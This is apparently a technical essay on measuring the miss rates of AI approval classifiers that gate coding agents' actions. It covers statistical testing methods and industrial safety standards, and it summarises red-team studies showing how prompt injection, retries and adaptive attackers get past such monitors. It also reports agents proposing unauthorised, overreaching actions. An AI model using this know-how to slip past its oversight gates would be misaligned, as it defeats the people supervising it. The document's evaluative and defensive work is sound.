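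In the example, the gate receives one dangerous demand a day, but a tester can present stored demands one after another. If each review takes five seconds, 10,900 reviews take about 15 hours. The hard part is obtaining 10,900 dangerous actions that are real or realistic, differ from one another and are correctly labeled.

Later writers also disagree about how much testing can show. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. He adds that where it is possible, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A gate with rare demands and fast tests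 seems a plausible candidate for quantification, if someone can supply the test examples.

### Starting from prior evidence

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian inference takes into account what the assessor knew before the test. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible miss rate, then revises those probabilities as results arrive. This can shorten a test considerably, but if the initial probabilities are optimistic, the final ones will be too unless the test is long.

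Zhao lists conservative Bayesian inference among the established methods for software whose assessors have incomplete prior knowledge. In a simple version, the assessor makes one statement that the evidence can support, for example "I am 90 percent confident that the miss rate is at most 0.01 percent." The method fills in the rest with whichever starting probabilities make the final claim weakest. Let θ be the starting confidence, ε the miss rate it refers to, and *t* the higher miss rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After *n* dangerous demands without a miss, the confidence that the miss rate is no higher than *t* is at least:

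θ(1 − ε)^*n* / (θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *t*)^*n*)

The formula uses the worst case for both good and bad gates. A good gate is least likely to have a clean run when its miss rate is exactly ε, and a bad gate is most likely to have one when its miss rate is just above *t*.

An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the miss rate is no higher than 0.01 percent needs about 830 clean demands to be 95 percent confident that it is no higher than 0.1 percent. The number rises to about 1,730 with 80 percent starting confidence and about 3,270 with 50 percent. The last figure is more than the rule of three requires, so prior evidence this weak doesn't reduce the testing needed. Starting confidence that the gate meets the target itself doesn't reduce it either. If ε equals *t*, the formula returns θ however long the clean run is, because in the worst case the gate's miss rate is just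 on one side of the target or the other.

A single miss in the 830 demands would reduce the assessor's confidence from 95 percent to 66 percent or lower, because a miss is ten times as likely at a miss rate of 0.1 percent as at 0.01 percent.

For conventional software, the starting confidence might come from a rigorous development process, a mathematical proof about part of the program, or a long record with similar products. An approval classifier has little such evidence behind it. Nobody could defend 90 percent confidence in a miss rate of 0.01 percent when this kind of gate had miss rates of 11 and 17 percent in its maker's own tests. The method would become useful if later gates built up a good record on the kinds of action that matter.

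### Choosing the threshold from examples

The calculations so far test a gate whose threshold is already fixed. Conformal risk control works in the other direction, starting from a permitted miss rate and using labelled examples to choose a threshold that meets it. *What Can Be Enforced?* applies the method to agents' actions. For a single action, it works like this:

1. Collect *n* dangerous actions and record the classifier's score for each.
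2. Choose the permitted miss rate, α.
3. Multiply *n* + 1 by α and round down to a whole number, *k*.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the *k*th lowest.
5. Block every action that scores at or above the threshold. If *k* is zero, block everything.

With 99 dangerous examples and a permitted miss rate of 5 percent, *k* is 5. The threshold is the fifth-lowest score, so the gate would miss the four examples below it.

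Suppose the next dangerous action is exchangeable with the 99 examples, meaning that the order in which the 100 actions came carries no information. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The gate misses the action only if its score falls in one of the lowest five places, which has a 5 percent chance. This holds for any distribution of scores and any classifier, however poor. But with a poor classifier, the gate will block many harmless actions because they score above the threshold.

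Because *k* is rounded down, it is zero whenever α is below 1/(*n* + 1), and the gate then has to block every action. Anthropic's 52 examples could therefore support a permitted miss rate no lower than 1/53, or 1.9 percent. A target of 0.1 percent needs at least 999 examples, and the example company's 0.027 percent needs about 3,650.

These numbers are about a third of those from the rule of three because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of examples the designer might have collected, but the company will use one gate calibrated on one set. With 999 examples and a target of 0.1 percent, the threshold is the lowest score in the set. The chance that this gate misses more than 0.1 percent is 0.999^999, or about 37 percent. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the designer needs 2,995 examples, the same number as before.

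### Why every model had to block everything

Ray tried the method on 23 models, using 97 harmless items and 35 dangerous ones from the AgentDojo benchmark. Each model scored all 132 items. Ray repeatedly split the items in half, set the threshold on one half, and tested it on the other.

At a permitted miss rate of 5 percent, all 23 models had to block everything because the sample was too small. Half of 35 is 17 or 18, and 5 percent of 18 or 19 is less than one, so *k* was zero and even a perfect classifier would have received the same threshold.

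With a 10 percent target, *k* was one, so the lowest-scoring dangerous example in each split set the threshold alone. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, the gate missed only 1 percent of the dangerous items but blocked 78 percent of the harmless ones. If even one dangerous example scores low, the threshold has to drop to that score, and most harmless items score above it and are blocked. With a 20 percent target, Gemma's average miss rate was 13.8 percent, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4 percent, so its true miss rate could be above the target.

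Ray tested four permitted miss rates for each model, which makes 92 combinations:

| Result | Combinations |
| --- | --- |
| The gate blocked everything | 24 |
| Upper confidence limit on the miss rate was within the target | 26 |
| Average miss rate was within the target, but the upper limit was not | 42 |

A better classifier blocks fewer harmless calls once there are enough examples to set a threshold. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, Ray compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at a permitted miss rate of 10 percent. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, blocked every harmless call, the 3-billion version blocked 58 percent, and the 7-billion version blocked 3 percent. At a permitted miss rate of 5 percent, every version blocked all calls, again because there were too few examples.

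### Repeated tests and independent ones

These numbers are all counts of independent demands, and a large test may contain fewer of those than it appears to. In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the 720 runs were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4 percent. If each scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent observations, and the limit would be about 4 percent.

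The number of independent observations is probably in between. Statisticians approximate it as *n* / (1 + (*r* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the total number of runs, *r* is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how strongly runs of the same scenario agree. If ρ is 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 130 independent ones.

The gate also had few harmful actions to stop in this test, because fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. The result is good evidence about the agent and its protections combined, but it is weak evidence of the gate's own miss rate.

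A tester can measure how much there is to learn from repeating a test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* runs each task several times and scores its consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If a gate scores close to 1, the tester learns almost nothing by running the same command again.

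Rewording a request can add more test cases. Zhao cites an experiment in which formatting changes that preserved meaning altered the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. But ten wordings of "clean up the PR" all test the same confusion about consent, so they are less useful than tests of ten unrelated mistakes.

### Labels at very low error rates

Someone has to label which actions were dangerous, and when the miss rate is 0.1 percent, a few wrong labels can outnumber the real misses. Suppose a gate blocks every dangerous action in a test, but 1 percent of the 3,000 actions labeled dangerous are harmless and the gate correctly allows them. The tester would wrongly record 30 misses. Labels on agents' actions often have an error rate above 1 percent. In the first independent test of auto mode, a person who rechecked 50 labels disagreed with six.

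Reviewers who overlook dangerous actions make the gate look better than it is. If reviewers of live traffic notice only half of the dangerous actions that the gate allows, 3,000 dangerous demands with no recorded miss only rule out miss rates above 0.2 percent, rather than 0.1 percent. Using a second model as the reviewer doesn't solve this if it tends to miss the same actions as the gate. Zhao points out that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share, so someone has to audit a set of reference cases.

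Conformal thresholds are especially sensitive to labelling errors when *k* is one, because a single mislabelled example can determine the threshold. Ray's data may contain such errors. The benchmark labels an item dangerous if it was an attacker's instruction, but the models received only the instruction's text, which sometimes looks like an ordinary request. Models from seven companies agreed with one another more than with the labels. A low score for an ordinary-looking instruction may be reasonable given only its text, but it still lowers the threshold.

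### Whose miss rate it is

The examples also have to match the operational profile, the mix of cases the gate will see in use. Zhao separates debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often failures will occur in use. A collection of difficult cases is useful for debugging but gives a misleading estimate of the failure rate. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, fixing 100 rare misses might help a gate's users less than fixing a frequent one, such as mistaking vague approval for consent.

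The profile also differs between users. In the November test, Claude Code's classifier missed 8 percent of unauthorised actions when requests stated their limits and 67 percent when they didn't. At those rates, if 90 percent of the unauthorised actions a team's agents proposed came after requests with stated limits, the team's miss rate would be about 14 percent. If only 10 percent did, it would be about 61 percent.

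To deal with this, a vendor could measure the miss rate separately for each kind of request, then weight the results by how often each customer's agents meet that kind. It could also test the difficult kinds more heavily and correct for that afterwards. But each kind needs enough dangerous examples, and Zhao warns that weighting cannot replace data from situations the test left out. A customer with an unusual deployment system may have no comparable examples in any test set.

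Zhao recommends stating the claim so that these limits are visible. In his example, he would accept a named version of a customer-service model for a named group of customers only if the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5 percent. An estimate of 1.8 percent with an upper limit of 2.9 percent would not support acceptance, even though the estimate itself is below 2.5 percent. A claim about a gate would also have to name the kinds of dangerous action it covers, and it would hold only while nobody was choosing inputs to defeat the gate.

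### When the gate changes

Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, so a program that has run well for years may be worse after one repair. They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired version for a long time without a failure.

Anthropic has published a small example. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks on auto mode. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and its surroundings. On a second set, which Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

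This was an improvement, but a 2 percent loss is large for a gate that aims for a much lower miss rate. Suppose an earlier version had caught 3,000 dangerous actions in a row, enough to support a claim that it misses at most 0.1 percent. If an update made the gate miss 2 percent of those actions, or 60, its miss rate would be 20 times the claimed limit. Some of Apollo's 2 percent may be ordinary variation between runs, and attacks differ from everyday overreach, so the loss on a customer's actions could be smaller or larger.

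Gates change often enough for this to be a routine problem. Trajectory Labs tested the version of Auto-review available on 17 July 2026, and OpenAI had replaced it by the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later. Zhao lists changes to a language model that call for reassessment, including changes to its weights, instructions, filters and the system that routes requests to it. Several of these can change without the customer doing anything.

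Evidence from an old version keeps some value if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that the old version meets the target, and 90 percent confident that the new one is at least as good, can be at least 85 percent confident that the new one meets the target, but needs new tests to be more confident than that.

Replaying a stored set of dangerous actions on each new version takes only hours, and it would catch a large loss like the one above. But if developers repeatedly adjust the gate until it passes the same set, they will fit it to those examples, and a clean run will then be much weaker evidence. They therefore need to collect extra examples and keep them out of tuning. The stored actions also go out of date when the vendor changes the agent, because a new agent may make different mistakes from the one that produced them.

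## What an attacker does to a measured error rate

The calculations so far assume that the gate's weaknesses don't affect which dangerous actions the agent attempts. A similar assumption is reasonable for a pressure vessel, since the pressure doesn't rise more often on days when the valve is stuck, and it is roughly reasonable for an agent's own mistakes. It doesn't hold for prompt injection, because an attacker has reason to look for dangerous actions the gate allows.

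In Zhao's formula, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) depends on P(*x*), the share of demands that take each form. Testing estimates the PFD for ordinary use, but an attacker who can influence the agent can change P. Suppose the example company has met its target, and its gate misses one dangerous action in 3,650. If an attacker can get the agent to propose an action that the gate misses, the PFD for this attacker is 1, even though the gate is the same, because its failures are systematic, meaning that it misses the same action every time.

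The attacker can also change other terms in the harm budget. More frequent attempts raise the share of actions that are dangerous, and targeting actions that skip the gate lowers its coverage. A company can't prepare for attacks just by entering a more pessimistic miss rate, because its other figures also come from ordinary use.

### Retries

If a classifier has a miss rate of 0.027 percent, an attacker whose tries are independent needs about 2,500 of them for an even chance of success and about 10,900 for a 95 percent chance. A tester also needs about 10,900 test cases without a miss to support the claimed rate. But the tester has to collect thousands of suitable examples, while the attacker can stop at the first one that works and probably reuse it.

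A vendor's customers mostly share one classifier, so a miss that an attacker finds against one customer will probably work against the others too. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. A vendor with a thousand such customers can expect accidents to cause a hundred severe events spread over a year, but an attacker could cause that many in an afternoon.

Published tests show how much retries help an attacker, though they measured agents rather than approval classifiers. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

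In July 2026 Anthropic published similar results in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5. On a benchmark built from a public attack competition, single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, and attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 percent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second rate would have been about 38 percent. The successes therefore probably clustered in the easier scenarios, and an attacker who can choose the scenario will choose an easy one.

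### A bound on risk under attack

*What Can Be Enforced?* extends the conformal guarantee to attacks. Ray starts with a permitted risk of δ over a session of *H* actions and a gate calibrated to a miss rate of δ/*H* per action. Ray then adds an attacker with a stated budget, which limits how far they can change the material the classifier reads. The attacker knows how the classifier scores actions and where the threshold is, and can adapt from one action to the next.

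The robustness margin η is the largest rise in the miss rate that any change within the budget can cause, at any threshold. Under attack, each action's miss rate is at most δ/*H* + η. Adding this up over *H* actions gives:

risk of harm in a session ≤ δ + *H*η

The risk can't exceed 100 percent, so the bound is useful only when *H*η is small. With 100 actions per session and a permitted session risk of 1 percent, the per-action target is 0.01 percent. If η is 0.01 percentage points, the limit on the session's risk doubles to 2 percent. If η is 1 percentage point, the formula gives 101 percent, which guarantees nothing.

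The bound is moderately cautious. Suppose a session has three actions, all dangerous. The classifier misses each one 5 percent of the time, and an attack can raise that rate by up to 20 percentage points. The bound on the chance of missing at least one action is then 75 percent. If the attacker achieves the full rise every time and the misses are independent, the actual chance is 58 percent, compared with 14 percent without the attack.

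A designer can restore the original guarantee by calibrating to δ/*H* − η, which leaves room for the attacker's effect. In the example with a target of 0.01 percent, an η of 0.004 percent would lower the target to 0.006 percent. The gate would then need at least 16,666 dangerous examples instead of 9,999, and would block more harmless actions. If η is at least δ/*H*, the target is zero or less, and the only gate this method can still guarantee is one that blocks everything.

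The designer must also verify η, the most that an attacker's changes can raise the miss rate. Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, can't do this because it gives only a lower limit on η, and the guarantee needs an upper limit. If testers try a thousand changes and the worst raises misses by 3 points, η is at least about 3 points, but the next change might raise misses by 30. More testing doesn't narrow this uncertainty the way it narrows a confidence interval for an average, because η is a maximum.

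Ray made one small change to the text that 11 models read when judging 35 dangerous items from the AgentDojo benchmark, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. Eight of the models missed 7 to 21 more items after the change, a rise in miss rate of 20 to 60 percentage points. For the other three, the difference could have been due to chance. Ray chose the change in advance and used the same one on every model, so an attacker who tailored it to a particular model could probably raise the miss rate further.

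A 20-point margin is far too large for a safety function, because even in a session with only one action, the designer would have to accept more than a 20 percent risk of harm to leave any room for calibration. However, the judges scored short instructions without the surrounding conversation, and none was a commercial gate. Ray also cautions that a test at one threshold can't show how well a gate calibrated with a margin would perform.

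Ray's attacker changes what the classifier reads but not the proposed action or its effects. A real attacker who has influenced the agent may also affect which dangerous action it proposes, and the bound leaves this out. When that happens, the calibration examples no longer represent the demands, and the guarantee can fail even if η is zero.

### What commissioned testers found

Anthropic hired two outside organisations to attack auto mode. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. Its three datasets covered broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. At the lower rate, an attacker making independent attempts would need about 14 tries on average to get one past the classifier, instead of about eight.

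Because Apollo supplied the dangerous actions itself, this test measures the gate directly. Anthropic warns against treating 7 percent as the rate in real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted. The real rate could be higher, because openly malicious actions are often easier to recognise than mistakes about consent, and the gate missed 17 percent of real overreaching actions in March. The test also used the same attacks on the old and new versions, so it doesn't show how well the new version would stop an attacker who had studied it.

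The Trajectory Labs test, with its 72 prompt-injection scenarios, covered Codex as well as Claude Code:

| Configuration | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models, no added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The zero result supports an upper limit of about 0.4 percent counting attempts, or 4 percent counting scenarios, but only for attacks from the same pool. Trajectory Labs developed those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then ran them unchanged on the newer ones. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that attacks outside that fixed set succeeded in three, three and four runs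 out of five. These samples are too small to give a general rate.

The Codex figures are more informative about a gate's effect, because many attacks succeeded without one. Auto-review and the sandbox together reduced successes by a factor of about 3.3, well short of the minimum factor of 10 for SIL 1. The test used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, without either company's own browser protections.

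OpenAI's own test gave a much better result. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review denied 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of serious harm. Adding destructive deletions and data tampering lowered the figure to 90.2 percent, mainly because the reviewer rated some of the damage as too minor to block, and the researchers often agreed. These percentages are based on requests that the reviewer judged, whereas the 5.83 percent is based on attacks on the whole product, some of which may never have reached the reviewer.

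### The same model against a stronger attacker

Anthropic shows how far a rate can move when only the attacker changes, in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The security company Gray Swan has an automated attacker that learns from its successes and failures. Gray Swan trained it on 40 programming scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. It later built a stronger version with longer and more varied training. The results for Claude Opus 5, with extended reasoning on, were:

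| Attacker | Protection | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Original | Input probes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger | None | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger | Input probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

With the probes on, the original attacker eventually succeeded in more than a quarter of the scenarios, even though only about one in 250 attempts worked. The stronger attacker succeeded in every scenario, and its success rate per attempt was 47 times as high.

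These tests covered the agent and the probes that screen its inputs, but not the approval classifier, so they don't give the classifier's miss rate. They also deliberately favored the attacker, which had trained on the same scenarios and could keep trying. Anthropic considers the stronger version a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to have those advantages. But the approval classifier is also a learned model, and the system card doesn't report how it performs against either version. The card's tests of auto mode used attacks that red-teamers had developed against Opus 4.7.

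A change elsewhere in the product can have a similar effect. In the July card, the original attacker succeeded in 0.56 percent of attempts against an unprotected Opus 5, about a fifth of the September figure. The September test was the first to include a safeguard that sends requests resembling cyberattacks to an older model, Opus 4.8. That model is easier to mislead, and it answered 57 percent of the requests in the Opus 5 test. This safeguard against one kind of misuse probably explains most of the increase in the success rate of another kind of attack.

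### Raising the attacker's cost

Layered defences stop many attacks. The best published evidence is a browser test in the July card, with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, about 406 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded (31.5 percent). With auto mode on, one succeeded. The agent was easy to mislead, so the safeguards had many attacks to stop, unlike in the Trajectory Labs test. But the attacks were again a fixed set, and the result doesn't separate the approval classifier's contribution from that of the input probes.

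Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because one examines incoming data and the other examines outgoing actions. That difference is a reason to expect different errors. If each layer missed 10 percent of attacks and the misses were independent, only 1 percent would get past both. But an attacker who can retry will look for attacks in that 1 percent, and the layers' average miss rates don't limit how often such an attack works once someone has found it.

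Another defense is to restrict the classifier's inputs, as Anthropic does by removing tool results. Text that doesn't reach the classifier can't directly change its score, however an attacker words it. In Ray's terms, this limits η by design, without testing every possible change. The protection is incomplete because some project text still reaches the classifier and the attacker may influence the agent's commands.

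One lesson for designers in Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) is that a gate needs enough context to decide correctly, but more context exposes it to more prompt injection. After the Apollo test, Anthropic largely avoided this conflict by adding facts that the software looks up, such as whether a repository is public or contains unsaved work. An outsider can't rewrite these facts as easily as a web page.

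Telling the classifier where an instruction came from may help too, if the model can use the information. Ray made 123 pairs of cases in which the action and the wording were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher danger score in about 97 percent of pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 56 percent, little better than guessing.

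Lowering an attack's success rate helps most when someone notices the failures. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5 percent chance of getting the attacker caught and shut out. If 0.39 percent of attempts succeed, the attacker has about a 7 percent chance of succeeding before being shut out. If 18.21 percent succeed, the chance is about 82 percent. With no detection and unlimited attempts, the attacker eventually succeeds at either rate. Codex's limit on repeated denials therefore provides some security as well as convenience, although it doesn't stop an attacker from starting again with another user's agent.

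### Why safety and security have separate standards

Engineers can use the records of similar valves to estimate how often valves seize, and making the estimate doesn't change how often they seize. The frequency of attacks depends on who wants to attack, what they would gain and how well the defences work, so past records are a poor guide. An attacker may also switch to a different weakness as soon as engineers fix one.

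The standards largely separate safety from security. According to its scope, the third edition of IEC 61508's part 2, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026, covers malicious acts only in the hazard and risk analysis (IEC, 2026). For the rest, it refers readers to the IEC 62443 series on industrial control systems and the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security. A technical report, IEC TR 63069, explains how to coordinate safety and security work.

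IEC 62443 has four security levels, which are easy to confuse with the four SILs. It defines them by the attacker that a system must withstand:

| Security level | Protection against |
| --- | --- |
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, specialised skills and moderate motivation |
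| SL 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, specialised skills and high motivation |

None of these levels corresponds to a number of failures per hour. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, engineers judge how feasible an attack is. In one of the standard's methods, they consider the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and opportunity the attack would require. They combine the attack's feasibility with the severity of its consequences to decide how much protection is necessary.

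The company therefore needs two separate claims about the approval classifier. A measured miss rate can support a safety claim about overeager actions and honest mistakes, because those don't depend on anyone finding the classifier's weaknesses. Prompt injection requires a security claim, because an attacker can search for those weaknesses. The distinction also matters after an incident, because a failure caused by an attacker is little evidence of whether the classifier stayed within its accidental failure rate.

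### What a security claim would state

A security claim describes the attacker and the outcome the attacker must not achieve. For the example company, it might read: "An outsider cannot get customer records out of this environment within 10,000 attempts, even if they know how the gate works and can edit any web page or file the agent reads." It would also state the product's version and configuration. One successful attack under these conditions would refute the claim, whereas a claim about a miss rate allows for some misses.

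To support this claim with the classifier alone, the company would need an upper limit on what any attack within those terms can achieve. None of the tests above provides one, and neither maker guarantees one. According to Crosley, Anthropic responded to the August report by calling auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of network connections.

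A more modest claim would state how much effort the gate has withstood, much as safe-makers rate a safe by how many minutes it resists a skilled person with specified tools. The company could report the testers' skills, what they knew about the gate, how long they worked, how many attempts they made and what they achieved. This would help a customer judge whether an attack would be worth the effort for likely attackers, but the report would need updating as attackers improve. Apollo Research plans periodic tests of this kind, and further tests when a developer releases a new version of its gate or when the models the gate supervises become more dangerous.

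## How industrial safety standards treat machine learning

A safety integrity level (SIL) requires both a low miss rate and compliance with IEC 61508's rules for developing software. Those rules assume that engineers specify the software's behaviour before they build it. Standards committees are now working out what to require of software that learns its behaviour from examples.

### What IEC 61508 requires of software

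Under the software part of the current edition (IEC, 2010), engineers first specify what the software must do to keep the equipment safe, then design the architecture, divide it into modules and write the code. They test in the opposite order, from single modules to the complete system.

At each step, developers must be able to trace every requirement forward to the design and tests, and the design back to the requirements. Suppose the pressure vessel's specification requires the controller to close the valve above 12 bar. An assessor can trace that requirement to the line of code that compares the sensor reading with 12, and then to tests at 11.9 and 12.1 bar.

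The standard also lists techniques for each step, such as restricted programming languages, coding standards and static analysis, which inspects code without running it. It rates each technique for each SIL, from highly recommended to not recommended, and developers who depart from a strong recommendation have to justify it.

Finally, someone independent of the developers assesses the work. A higher SIL requires more independence, up to an assessor from a separate organisation. In the draft third edition, IEC adds minimum levels of independence for verification, validation, audit and assessment. Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs are independent of Anthropic, but they tested only how its gate behaves. A functional safety assessor would also examine the hazard analysis, the specification and the records of each change.

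Under the standard, a SIL belongs to a complete safety function. IEC notes in the draft that developers can apply the standard to one part of a function, but that this gives the part no final SIL, so a vendor could not sell a "SIL 2 classifier" for customers to add to any agent. The standard also doesn't cover a system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own with less than SIL 1 performance. A company that could accept a severe event every nine days, the rate the example gate achieves, would therefore need no SIL.

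### Where a trained model cannot comply

The most detailed guide to applying these rules to machine learning is *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, known as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

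TR 5469 separates the software that runs a model from the values the model has learned. Engineers can review the software in the usual way, including its mathematical libraries and the compiler. The learned values of a neural network are often too complex for anyone to understand or verify. An annex goes through the techniques in IEC 61508 one by one:

| Technique | How far it works for a trained model |
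| --- | --- |
| Tracing requirements into the design | Difficult where nobody can list every case a requirement covers |
| Coding standards and restricted languages | Suitable for the libraries, very difficult for the model |
| Static analysis | Suitable for the libraries, harder for the model |
| Formal proof | Possible for parts, hardly possible for the whole system |
| Probabilistic testing | Suitable, with a target probability and a carefully specified test set |
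| Analysing the impact of changes | Suitable, if developers plan for model changes from the start |

The annex illustrates the first row with a requirement to detect all pedestrians on a road. Engineers would have to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. The requirement "block anything the user has not authorised" has the same problem.

For a model trained on examples, the training data take the place of a written specification. A gate built on a language model differs slightly because it has written instructions. An assessor could trace Anthropic's rule against force-pushes back to a hazard, but not forward to its implementation, because no identifiable part of the model carries out the rule.

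Engineers normally give each hazard its own countermeasure so they can test the countermeasures separately. Training data added to deal with one risk can change how a model handles another. Something similar happened after the Apollo test, when Anthropic strengthened its classifier and the new version missed a few attacks that the old one had caught.

Testers of ordinary code can also check that their tests have exercised every branch of the program. A neural network's structure doesn't correspond to the structure of the problem as a program's does, so testers who counted the parts of the network they had exercised would learn little about which situations they had covered.

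### Artificial intelligence in the 2010 edition

The 2010 edition lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of techniques for software architecture. The entry concerns software that forecasts or corrects faults in a system. The standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1, and recommends against it at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

"Not recommended" means that a developer who uses the technique must justify it and get the assessor's agreement. The entry is therefore not a ban on machine learning, though engineers sometimes cite it as one. The blank entry at SIL 1 does not permit an approval classifier, which makes the safety decision itself and would still have to satisfy the rest of the standard. ISO/IEC TR 5469 says that the entry was under review for future editions and that some other functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

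### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts each use of AI by its role in the safety system and by how well engineers can assure the technology. It gives six usage levels, which apply to agents roughly as follows:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example with a software agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A classifier that allows or blocks actions |
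| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A model that checks whether the gate is working |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model that drafts blocking rules, which then run as ordinary code |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | A model that helps write a monitoring display |
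| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | The agent, whose proposals create the demands |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | A model in a sandbox with no route to the protected system |

One product can need more than one level. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help turn a machinery safety standard into a rule for robots working near people. The distance between person and robot must be at least:

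*v* × *T* + *d*

Here *v* is the maximum speed at which the robot and a person can approach each other, *T* is the time the system takes to detect a person and send a stop signal, and *d* is 1.5 times the robot's maximum braking distance. With a speed of 1.5 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a braking distance of 0.2 metres, the minimum distance is 0.6 metres. Ordinary code applies the rule while the robot runs, so the language model is at level B1. But the person is found in the camera image by a neural network, which is at level A1. If the network fails to detect someone, the code has no distance to check.

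The second part of the scheme has three technology classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

In TR 5469, ISO/IEC expects deep learning models to fall into Class II or III. At levels A1 to C, a Class II component needs an appropriate set of extra requirements, and TR 5469 identifies no suitable set for Class III. At level D, existing safety methods are enough for any class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Only level D allows a model that keeps learning while in use.

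### Where an approval classifier belongs

The example company's gate is at level A1. Without it, the company would have a severe event every day, so the gate is the safety function. A vendor might prefer to call it level C, which includes AI that adds protection and "whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk". Level C is right if backups and fixed rules would still keep harm within the budget without the gate.

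The same classifier can therefore be at different levels for different hazards. If an administrator's deny rule already stops a command, the classifier is extra protection against that command. For a vague request to tidy up a shared repository, the classifier may be the only protection. If a company lets its agents run unattended because it has installed a gate, it is relying on that gate, however its documentation describes it.

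The Codex sandbox doesn't put Auto-review at level D either, because Auto-review can approve actions that go beyond the sandbox, and its mistakes then have effects outside it.

The technology class is harder to settle. For Class II, the company would need methods that show the gate achieves the necessary risk reduction. TR 5469 suggests four questions about the test data, here applied to a gate:

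1. Do the data include every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis?
2. Do they cover the reasonable variations of each scenario?
3. Are there enough examples of each, and are they diverse enough?
4. Does the gate give stable answers when a case changes in ways that shouldn't matter?

Anthropic's 52 real examples are too few to answer the first three questions for a gate that must miss fewer than one dangerous action in 3,650. The gate also did badly when Yang and colleagues left the limits of a request unstated, and a larger test set would not fix this, because someone must first decide what the limits are. ISO/IEC says more generally that a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because how the safety function is defined depends on the specification.

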